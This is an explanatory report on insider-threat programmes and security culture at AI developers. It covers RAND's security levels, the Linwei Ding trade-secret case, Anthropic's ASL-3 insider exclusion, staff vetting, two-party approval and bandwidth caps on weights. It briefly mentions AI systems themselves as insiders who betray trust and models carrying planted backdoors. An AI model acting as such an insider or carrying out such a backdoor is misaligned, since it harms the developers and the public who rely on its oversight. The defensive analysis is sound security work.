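# Security culture and insider-threat programmes at AI developers

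## What these programmes are and what they protect

An insider-threat programme is the staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the organisation's premises, systems or information, including contractors. Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how staff treat security when nobody is checking. Most experience with both comes from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other organisations that guarded valuable assets long before large AI models existed. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now face the same problem with assets that are very expensive to make but very cheap to copy.

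### What an AI developer has to lose

The most obvious of these assets is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and many of its safeguards.

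Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Other thefts may have stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

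Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, which take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers. A method may fit into a sentence, and it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can give one away in a conference talk or a casual conversation without noticing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who learns the latest techniques could therefore save years.

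Developers also hold models that they have not released. Some have no safeguards, because researchers want to see what the model can do without them. Researchers have trained others to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that tighter security should start with these internal models, because they may be the most dangerous ones a company has and outsiders know least about them. Developers also store customers' conversations, files and account details, and losing these hurts people outside the company.

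An insider can do damage without taking anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes the data that goes into a model among a developer's critical assets, because someone who tampers with it could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The same goes for the company's code. Security specialists say that code and data have integrity when they are what their owners think they are.

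### Three kinds of insider

Writers on security disagree about who counts as an insider. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) extend the term to AI systems that an organisation trusts with access, and define an insider as someone who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went further in its 2008 guidance by describing an insider as an adversary, which it defines as someone with malicious aims. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of security failures written for nuclear managers, Bunn and Sagan (2014) object that such a definition draws attention away from people who cause serious harm without meaning to. Counting everyone with authorised access as an insider avoids this problem and covers three groups.

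Malicious insiders do harm on purpose. Robert Hanssen, a senior analyst at the FBI, spied for Russia until his arrest, and in 2001 a court convicted him on fifteen counts of espionage. He searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided internal moves that would have required a lie-detector test.

Negligent insiders cause harm through carelessness. For example, as director of the CIA, John Deutch handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet.

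Compromised insiders do harm because an outsider deceives them, coerces them or has hacked their accounts. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and forced the managers to help them carry off £26 million. The bank had designed its vault so that only two managers acting together could open it. The thieves took both families. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing accomplice, and a court acquitted him.)

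These groups call for different defences. Screening for loyalty would not have stopped Deutch, and no background check stops people from protecting their families. People also change. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turned to harmful acts only after joining the organisation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the security scale that the industry usually uses. Its researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and consulted experts on how feasible each attack was for each class. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. From this they derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level should stop. Each level includes the measures of every level below it.

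| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try many targets at random | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Regular compulsory training; drills that identify staff who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; a scheme for reporting security risks |
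| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-backed groups | An advanced insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. RAND warned that an organisation at SL2 has no defences designed against insiders, although they are among the biggest risks it faces. RAND put employees and criminal gangs at the same level because robust defence against either takes a similar amount of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A single level is therefore an imprecise description, since a company that is good at keeping hackers out but poor at watching its own staff could still look close to SL3. SL3 also does not fully address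 employees who work for a foreign intelligence service, because states are the attackers considered at SL4 and SL5. Martin and Mercer consider insiders whom a hostile state has recruited and directs to be potentially the most harmful.

RAND (2024) said in its press release for the report that insider-threat programmes were among several priority measures that few developers had put in place, and that all of them were feasible within a year. More than two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) broke SL3 down into 262 specific controls that a developer could introduce step by step in six to twelve months.

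The latest assessment is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed the leading developers broadly at SL3. These judgements roughly agree, but none is a published audit, and RAND never meant the levels as a certificate.

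Falling a fraction of a level short of SL3 matters a good deal, because protection against insiders begins at that level. Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the required level. Anthropic has since tried to close the gap by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving dozens of employees to security work, according to a spokesperson cited in *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

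### Where the idea of security culture comes from

A developer can buy most of what is on RAND's list, but not employees who care whether it works. The nuclear industry first learned this in relation to accidents. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test in which the operators had switched off protective systems and broken operating rules. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. The group's revised account of 1992 put more of the blame on the reactor's design and the institutions behind it, but still treated poor safety culture as a root cause of the disaster.

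The idea later spread from preventing accidents to preventing theft and sabotage, and in 2008 the IAEA published a guide to nuclear security culture. The agency's model has a layered structure, which it took from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. The bottom layer is beliefs and attitudes, above all the belief that a credible threat exists and that security matters. Management systems rest on these and include written policies, clear responsibilities, training, and ways of reporting and correcting faults. The top layer is the behaviour of leaders and ordinary staff. An outsider can watch behaviour and read policies but has to infer beliefs, so the agency's self-assessment method relies partly on surveys and interviews. Managers can rewrite a policy in a week, but beliefs change slowly and mostly in response to what people see their superiors do.

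Security differs from safety in that it must deal with people who study the defences, rather than only with hazards such as floods or failing pumps. Bunn and Sagan point out that many people in nuclear security trained as engineers or safety specialists and tend to assume that a system will keep working once it has passed its assessment. But an insider watches the system every day and looks for times when it fails.

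### How strong protection fails

In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. A neighbouring building processed medical isotopes on Thursdays, and the radiation from its chimney set off the American detector. So on those days the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everybody who worked there knew this, so an insider could have timed a theft for a Thursday.

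Something similar happened on a larger scale at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the United States keeps enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing and set off several alarms. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building and pouring blood on it. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras that guards could have used to check the alarms had been broken for months, and managers had tolerated both problems. Armed guards inside heard the hammering and took it for construction work, although it was before dawn. Although the intruders were outsiders, trusted staff were responsible for the failure. In 2004 government inspectors had already found that the contractor guarding Y-12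 had for years told its guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the exercises earned $2.2 million in bonuses.

At both sites the equipment was good, but people had stopped using it properly. The shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, shows that a good security culture also depends on working procedures and records. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people there. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors for years. Some officers kept quiet because he would soon move to another base, and some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer over his political statements would look like discrimination. Those were failures of culture, but an officer who did want to act faced a slow and cumbersome removal procedure. The army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed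 them when a soldier moved on, so Hasan's permanent record contained only good reviews. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had been writing to a foreign terrorist, and each believed that the other was watching him. Better attitudes alone would not have fixed the records or the misunderstanding between the two offices.

Eugene Habiger, a former security chief at the US Department of Energy, told Bunn in an interview that "good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture." This is a rule of thumb, and nobody measured the percentages. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how many sites have the same bad habits without suffering for it. The cases do show that expensive protection can fail for ordinary reasons, such as tiredness with false alarms or reluctance to make trouble for a colleague. There is little reason to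 think that AI researchers are immune to these. Bunn and Sagan found the "not in my organisation" assumption strongest where employers regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite, a description that many AI companies would accept.

Other parts of the comparison carry over less well. An inventory check can reveal stolen uranium but not a copied file, because the original is still there. The AI industry's public record of security incidents is also short and mostly concerns carelessness. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. The company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Then an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

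### The order of the work

A developer setting up a programme first has to choose which insiders to guard against, since measures that catch a careless engineer may do nothing about a recruited spy. It then limits who can reach the weights and the research, so that it has fewer people to train and watch. Next it trains staff and appoints security champions, members of ordinary teams who promote security part-time and link their team to the security department. Trained staff then need a safe way to report what they notice, and somebody has to investigate their reports. Finally, the developer has to do the two jobs that organisations most easily put off, which are measuring whether the programme works and keeping it going when nobody outside funds or requires it.

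## Deciding which insiders to guard against, vetting staff and limiting access

An engineer planning a rival company and one recruited by a foreign intelligence service may have the same job and the same access, but the spy costs far more to stop. Past thefts in the industry can help a developer decide how far to go in guarding against insiders, and the best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding at Google.

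### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in data centres, and in that job he was authorised to read confidential documents about the company's AI hardware. From 21 May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he uploaded them to a personal Google account. He copied material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), this method helped him evade immediate detection.

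Published figures for what the former Google engineer took differ because they count different things. Courthouse News gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors treated 105 documents as trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, puts the trade secrets at more than two thousand pages. They described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

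Meanwhile, Ding was building a second career in China. He had been in touch with a Chinese recruiter since August 2020, according to The Wire China, which followed the trial. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and the following year he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing systems as large as he could.

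Google logged file transfers, compared where employees badged in with where they logged in, and reduced network access for staff travelling in China. Prosecutors said that it also restricted the trade secrets to employees who needed them for their work. Ding's lawyers disputed this, telling the jury that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury's verdict means that Google met this standard, but the standard is low for a company that wants to prevent theft.

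Ding first drew attention in December 2023, when he uploaded a much smaller batch of 66 files. Some contained information about employees, and Google's security staff suspected that he wanted to poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him on 8 December, while Ding was in China. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files in his possession. Fuller closed the case. Six days later Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

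On 29 December Google received a tip about Ding's presentation to investors. Its investigators went back through his activity logs only after this tip, and found the earlier uploads nineteen months after the first one. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

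In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious charge that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he made the uploads, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned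 over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government has imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the files to anyone, or that he opened the notes again after uploading them. Based on what the courts have accepted so far, he was an employee who wanted a bigger career than Google was giving him and copied the files to get a head start. A company that expects a thief to be a foreign agent could easily overlook such a person. Pre-employment checks would probably not have helped either, since his known contacts with the recruiter began more than a year after he joined.

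### The insiders that Anthropic left out

Anthropic has announced which insiders it is prepared to stop, which Google never did. It did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of commitments to tighten safeguards as its models become more dangerous. One tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. A company that meets ASL-3 should be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the model weights.

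On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to this standard. Eight days later it activated the ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The footnote, which the company reprinted in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), divides insiders by their access:

- Basic insider risk comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
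- Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its policy's scope. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this in its list of past versions, where it calls the change a minor revision.

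The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on whether an insider can request access, not on skill. A newly hired researcher who can request access counts as sophisticated even if she knows nothing about security, while a talented hacker in accounts who cannot is classed as basic. The amendment therefore removed from the standard the people best placed to take the weights.

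Anthropic's reasons concerned what a thief could do with this generation of models. The main danger it saw at this level was an amateur using a model to build a weapon, and it argued that stolen weights contribute little to that danger. A model that could do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher would also trigger the standard, but Anthropic held that the risks from such a model did not depend on theft. It left out the most capable state programmes for a similar reason, because it expected tests to confirm that the models would add little to the harm those programmes could already do.

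Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected publicly the day after the launch. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. He thought it could be a large share of the technical staff if it covered everyone who can work on the weights other than through a locked-down interface. He also doubted the claim about the danger, arguing that people may steal a model because it is valuable, regardless of its use for weapons, and that it could then spread widely. A model able to do a junior researcher's work could also speed up AI development at a company or in a country that takes less care.

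His most practical objection concerned criminal gangs, which Anthropic still promised to keep out under the standard. Gangs commonly break in by hacking an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. It is hard to see how a company can be highly protected against someone using a researcher's account if it is not protected against the researcher. The approval rule described below partially answers this objection, because a gang that controls one account would still need a second person's approval. But the rule would also hinder the researcher, so Anthropic could at least have promised that much protection against its own staff.

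Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had realised it could not meet the old wording and changed it just before it would have applied. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that would have been too burdensome to keep up, and he thought most other developers had made weaker commitments. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. He also pointed out that an engineer can judge security fairly well by asking how easily she could steal the weights herself, but if the standard no longer covers her, she cannot use the answer to judge whether her employer is keeping its word.

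A second dispute, later in 2025, concerned people at Anthropic's cloud providers. Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build competing models. Critics argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights from machines in its data centres. The ASL-3 standard explicitly covers corporate espionage teams, so the critics believed Anthropic was in breach of it. Anthropic staff replied that people at a cloud provider with authorised access count as insiders, and that the exclusion therefore applied to the most privileged of them. They also said that well-run clouds are built so that the provider's operators cannot read customers' data, even with physical access to the machine.

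The critics answered that nearly everyone they had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own workforce. The footnote's wording was also unclear. It refers to access to systems that process weights, which a data-centre manager may well have. One of the Anthropic employees in the exchange had read it as authorised access to the weights themselves, which very few people at a cloud provider would have. He could not explain the wording and said he would push for a clearer version. Depending on the reading, the group the standard does not cover numbers in the dozens or in the thousands. Anthropic does require companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, so those companies are supposed to guard against this risk even if the standard does not promise to stop it.

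These definitions come from version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced with a complete rewrite in February 2026. The current version, 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026. Since the rewrite, the company has published roadmaps with detailed safety goals and risk reports that estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. Its admission about sophisticated insiders in the August 2026 risk report is more candid than a footnote, but commits the company to less than a standard would.

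### Vetting in proportion to access

The division between basic and sophisticated insiders rests on the sound idea that the danger an employee poses depends heavily on what she can access. Greater access can also be a reason to check employees more closely, rather than to give up on guarding against them. The SL5 Standard, a proposal that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for defence against the most capable states, takes this approach. It is only at version 0.1, and no developer has announced meeting it, but security staff from the leading companies helped shape it.

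Under the draft, an organisation gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and to infrastructure that security depends on. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The organisation reviews the levels every year and whenever a position's duties change. Because the level belongs to the position, a technician who moves the weights between machines can have a higher level than a famous researcher who never works with them.

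Everyone fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire that the US government gives applicants for security clearance, which covers topics such as foreign contacts, travel, debts and past employers. In the private version, the employer can check the answers only against sources that a company may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, interviewers also speak to the employee and to people who can vouch for her character and reliability. Employees accept greater duties in writing at each higher level.

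| Level | Background checks | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86 and interviews | Giving notice of travel; acknowledgement of the two-party rule |
| SenL-5 | Private SF-86 and interviews | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

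After hiring, the employer repeats screening at intervals that shrink from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive post or when monitoring raises a concern. Repeat checks make sense because most known insiders became a threat only after they had joined.

Ding's career gives a rough idea of what such a schedule might achieve. He started at Google on 13 May 2019. With a check every 18 months, it would have rescreened him in November 2020, three months after his first messages to the recruiter. The next check would have come in May 2022, eight days before the first upload, and the one after that in November 2023, eleven days before he presented his company in Beijing. These checks would have been well timed, but for most of that period the outcome would have depended on what he wrote on the form, and he lied when Fuller asked him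 directly whether he had another job. By the last check, Ding had registered a company in Shanghai, which a diligent investigator might have found even if he had not disclosed it.

The scheme may also not have required Ding to report the recruiter. That duty starts at SenL-3, and Ding worked with chips and data-centre software. A company that grades posts mainly by their closeness to the weights could have put him at SenL-2. Where the duty does apply, it is useful even when employees lie, because an employee who hides a second job has broken a signed agreement, and the employer can then withdraw access without having to prove a theft.

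Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that these measures are enough. They call private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need the government's help to withstand these attackers, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A foreign intelligence service can choose recruits with clean public records, and companies cannot buy the intelligence that might expose them. In later wording of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* splits vetting into two routes. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears staff, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new law. The other is a five-level company scheme, which a developer can start on its own.

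### What the law allows, and the place of foreign researchers

Employment law, which was written with ordinary jobs in mind, restricts how developers can vet their staff. Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies whenever an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's background. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. These protections are reasonable for a criminal-records check, but they can defeat the purpose of a check on ties to a foreign intelligence service, because the report would show a spy what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate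 committee that the requirements can keep companies from making such checks at all.

One possible remedy is a narrow federal exemption for a few sensitive AI jobs. Another is for the government to keep the secret part of a file and give the company only a recommendation. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that offers developers help with vetting, could make this possible. Neither remedy would settle everything, and Thiergart and colleagues list privacy laws in California and Illinois among the unsolved problems for monitoring. They also have not worked out what equivalent screening would be for non-US citizens or staff in offices abroad.

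That last gap is large, because foreigners built much of the American AI industry. Just Security cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. In a recent count, 38 percent of researchers who published at the leading AI conferences had a first degree from a Chinese university, up from 29 percent five years earlier. If a developer shut such people out, many would join a competitor, possibly in China, which actively recruits them.

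Federal civil-rights law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company that interviewed only its Chinese-born engineers would risk lawsuits. The US government itself overreached with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Its prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the cases, and the Biden administration ended the programme.

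On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to anyone abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the order for those two models on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, but it could still impose the same requirement on future models. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry protested.

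The order rested on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Makers of aircraft and computer chips have worked under this rule for decades, and they manage it with written plans that set out who may see what. Just Security argues that AI developers should do the same and should base the decision on a person's access and contacts instead of nationality. US arms export rules provide a precedent. In certain cases, they do not treat nationality alone as a bar if the employer has screened staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing dealings with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

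If vetting is graded by access, most employees would get only a light check of their immigration status and of sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the most thorough vetting.

The two best-known insiders discussed so far support the argument. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, was an American. Ding was a Chinese citizen but had become a US permanent resident in 2021, and export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. So a ban on foreign persons would not have covered him when he made his first upload. A review of business ties in China might have caught him if he had answered honestly or someone had investigated.

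Vetting by contacts still affects some staff more than others. An engineer with parents in Chengdu will have regular travel and continuing contacts to declare, while a colleague with family in Ohio will not. The difference matters to security because a government can put pressure on relatives within its reach, much as the Northern Bank robbers did with the managers' families. The fairest available approach is probably to treat such ties as a reason for a conversation, and perhaps for extra protection, and to refuse people only for undisclosed ties or suspicious conduct. Nationality would still matter, because no licence exception covers Chinese nationals for the most sensitive technology, and the policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data. Just Security therefore accepts that a developer may have to keep some Chinese nationals off particular jobs, such as tests designed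 to draw weapons information out of a model.

### Fewer people with access, and a second signature

Limiting access reduces the number of people a developer must vet at the highest level. In 2024 Anthropic published plans to give each role only the permissions it needs, to compartmentalise training techniques as well as weights, and to build research tools that don't require direct access to the weights. Researchers can usually study a model's behaviour by sending it inputs and reading the results, without a copy of the weights.

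Developers also need separate limits on who can use a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee can do harm with an internal model without removing it from the developer's systems, for instance by using a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. The paper recommends that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access. These figures would have answered Greenblatt's first question.

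For the people who remain on the list, the standard precaution is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights proves her identity with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must then approve the request in real time. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Requiring a second person protects against a hacked account as well as a dishonest employee, since a hacker cannot approve his own request. Because access is temporary, few people have it at any given time, which makes unusual behaviour easier to spot.

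The SL5 draft is stricter, requiring one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian whenever an operation involves the weights. It suggests enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, so that each person holds only part of the secret that unlocks the weights. Security engineers also recommend rotating the pairs, so that two people have less chance to collude. Two authorised people must be present at all times in rooms that house protected systems, and even someone at SenL-4 may enter only with a SenL-5 escort.

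All of this assumes that the second person pays attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that approvers grant 80 percent of requests without reading them and catch every dishonest request they do read. A thief acting alone then succeeds 80 percent of the time. If careful reading exposes only half of dishonest requests, which may be more realistic when a researcher has a plausible reason for asking, the thief's chance rises to 90 percent, which is the 80 percent that nobody reads plus half of the remaining 20 percent.

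The consequences of a refusal matter almost as much. In the simpler case, where reading always exposes the thief, if a refusal had no consequences, a second attempt would raise her chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. If each refusal leads to a call from the security team, she gets only one try. Adding a second approver lowers her chance to 64 percent (0.8 times 0.8), but only if the two decide independently. In practice, each may assume that the other has read the request, in which case two approvers provide less protection than one.

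A better remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Reading 2,000 requests a year carefully, at ten minutes each, takes about 330 hours, and nobody will do that well on top of a research job. If better tools make 1,800 of those requests unnecessary, the remaining 200 take 33 hours, and a request for the weights becomes unusual enough to make an approver curious. It also helps if the system picks the approver at random, because a thief who can choose will ask a friend or whoever is busiest. The approver should also see the commands that the colleague intends to run, because someone can give a true reason for a request and still use the access to copy a file.

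No figure of this kind covers two people who act together, either willingly or because they are coerced, as the Northern Bank's managers were. An AI developer can make coercion harder by keeping its custodians' names confidential and by drawing the second approver from a group large enough that an attacker cannot know in advance whom to threaten.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights can still expose a thief who gets past the approver. A large model takes up terabytes, far more than the text it produces for users. A developer can therefore set an egress bandwidth limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the secure systems, at a level that ordinary work seldom reaches.

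A 2-terabyte model (again an invented figure) would take 20 days to steal under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, if the thief used the entire allowance. At 1 gigabyte a day it would take about five and a half years, and the thief's traffic would stand out long before then. She could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality, but even a file a quarter of the size would take well over a year to copy at that rate. The limit applies equally to a hacker, a spy and a disgruntled engineer, so nobody has to guess who the thief is.

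Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data preliminary when it introduced them in 2025. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Introducing the limits also had an immediate benefit, because the company had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why. The SL5 draft would make the limit physical so that it holds even if software defences fail, and any data above it would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several distant data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit might make such training infeasible. They have not yet settled on a figure for it.

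A cap on the volume of data sent out does almost nothing to protect research. If each of the 14,000 pages that Ding uploaded took up 100 kilobytes, the total would be 1.4 gigabytes, which he could have sent out in two days under the strictest limit in the example, though he took about a year. A cap also can't detect someone leaving with a method they have memorised. For documents like the ones Ding copied, it matters more to limit who can open them, and by his lawyers' figures more than 160,000 people could.

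## Training staff to recognise spying and avoid mistakes

Developers rely on staff training to prevent leaks that a cap on outgoing data can't stop, such as a researcher explaining a training method to a friendly stranger or leaving it on a whiteboard. They also rely on it to prevent the everyday mistakes that let hackers in.

### What AI developers teach

OpenAI's staff training includes a scenario set at a playground in San Francisco. A spy who regularly comes there with a child befriends an employee who has also brought a child, and asks about the employee's work during small talk. The Wall Street Journal described this and other parts of the training in an October 2026 article that Mint republished. Trainers warn that competitors and foreign states may offer staff money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. They tell of a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman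 who came to his hotel room with champagne. The spies then sent a red-haired woman, and later a young man.

In the sessions, staff also learn not to wear anything with OpenAI's logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport. They learn to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff is working for an outsider. They then get frequent reminders, some on Slack, the workplace chat service. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies.

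Most of this advice guards against outsiders who deceive staff or eavesdrop on them. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied company files to further his own career. Training might have stopped the colleague who scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China, if that colleague thought it was a harmless favour.

Good habits, such as wiping whiteboards, also achieve little if many staff can see sensitive information in internal systems. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure,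 according to one of the newspaper's sources.

It is hard to test whether the playground story works, because a company would have to send strangers to befriend its own employees. Phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file, are much easier to study, because an employer can send fake ones and count who falls for them. So the large experiments on security training are about phishing, and they took place in hospitals, banks and other ordinary workplaces.

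### What the phishing experiments found

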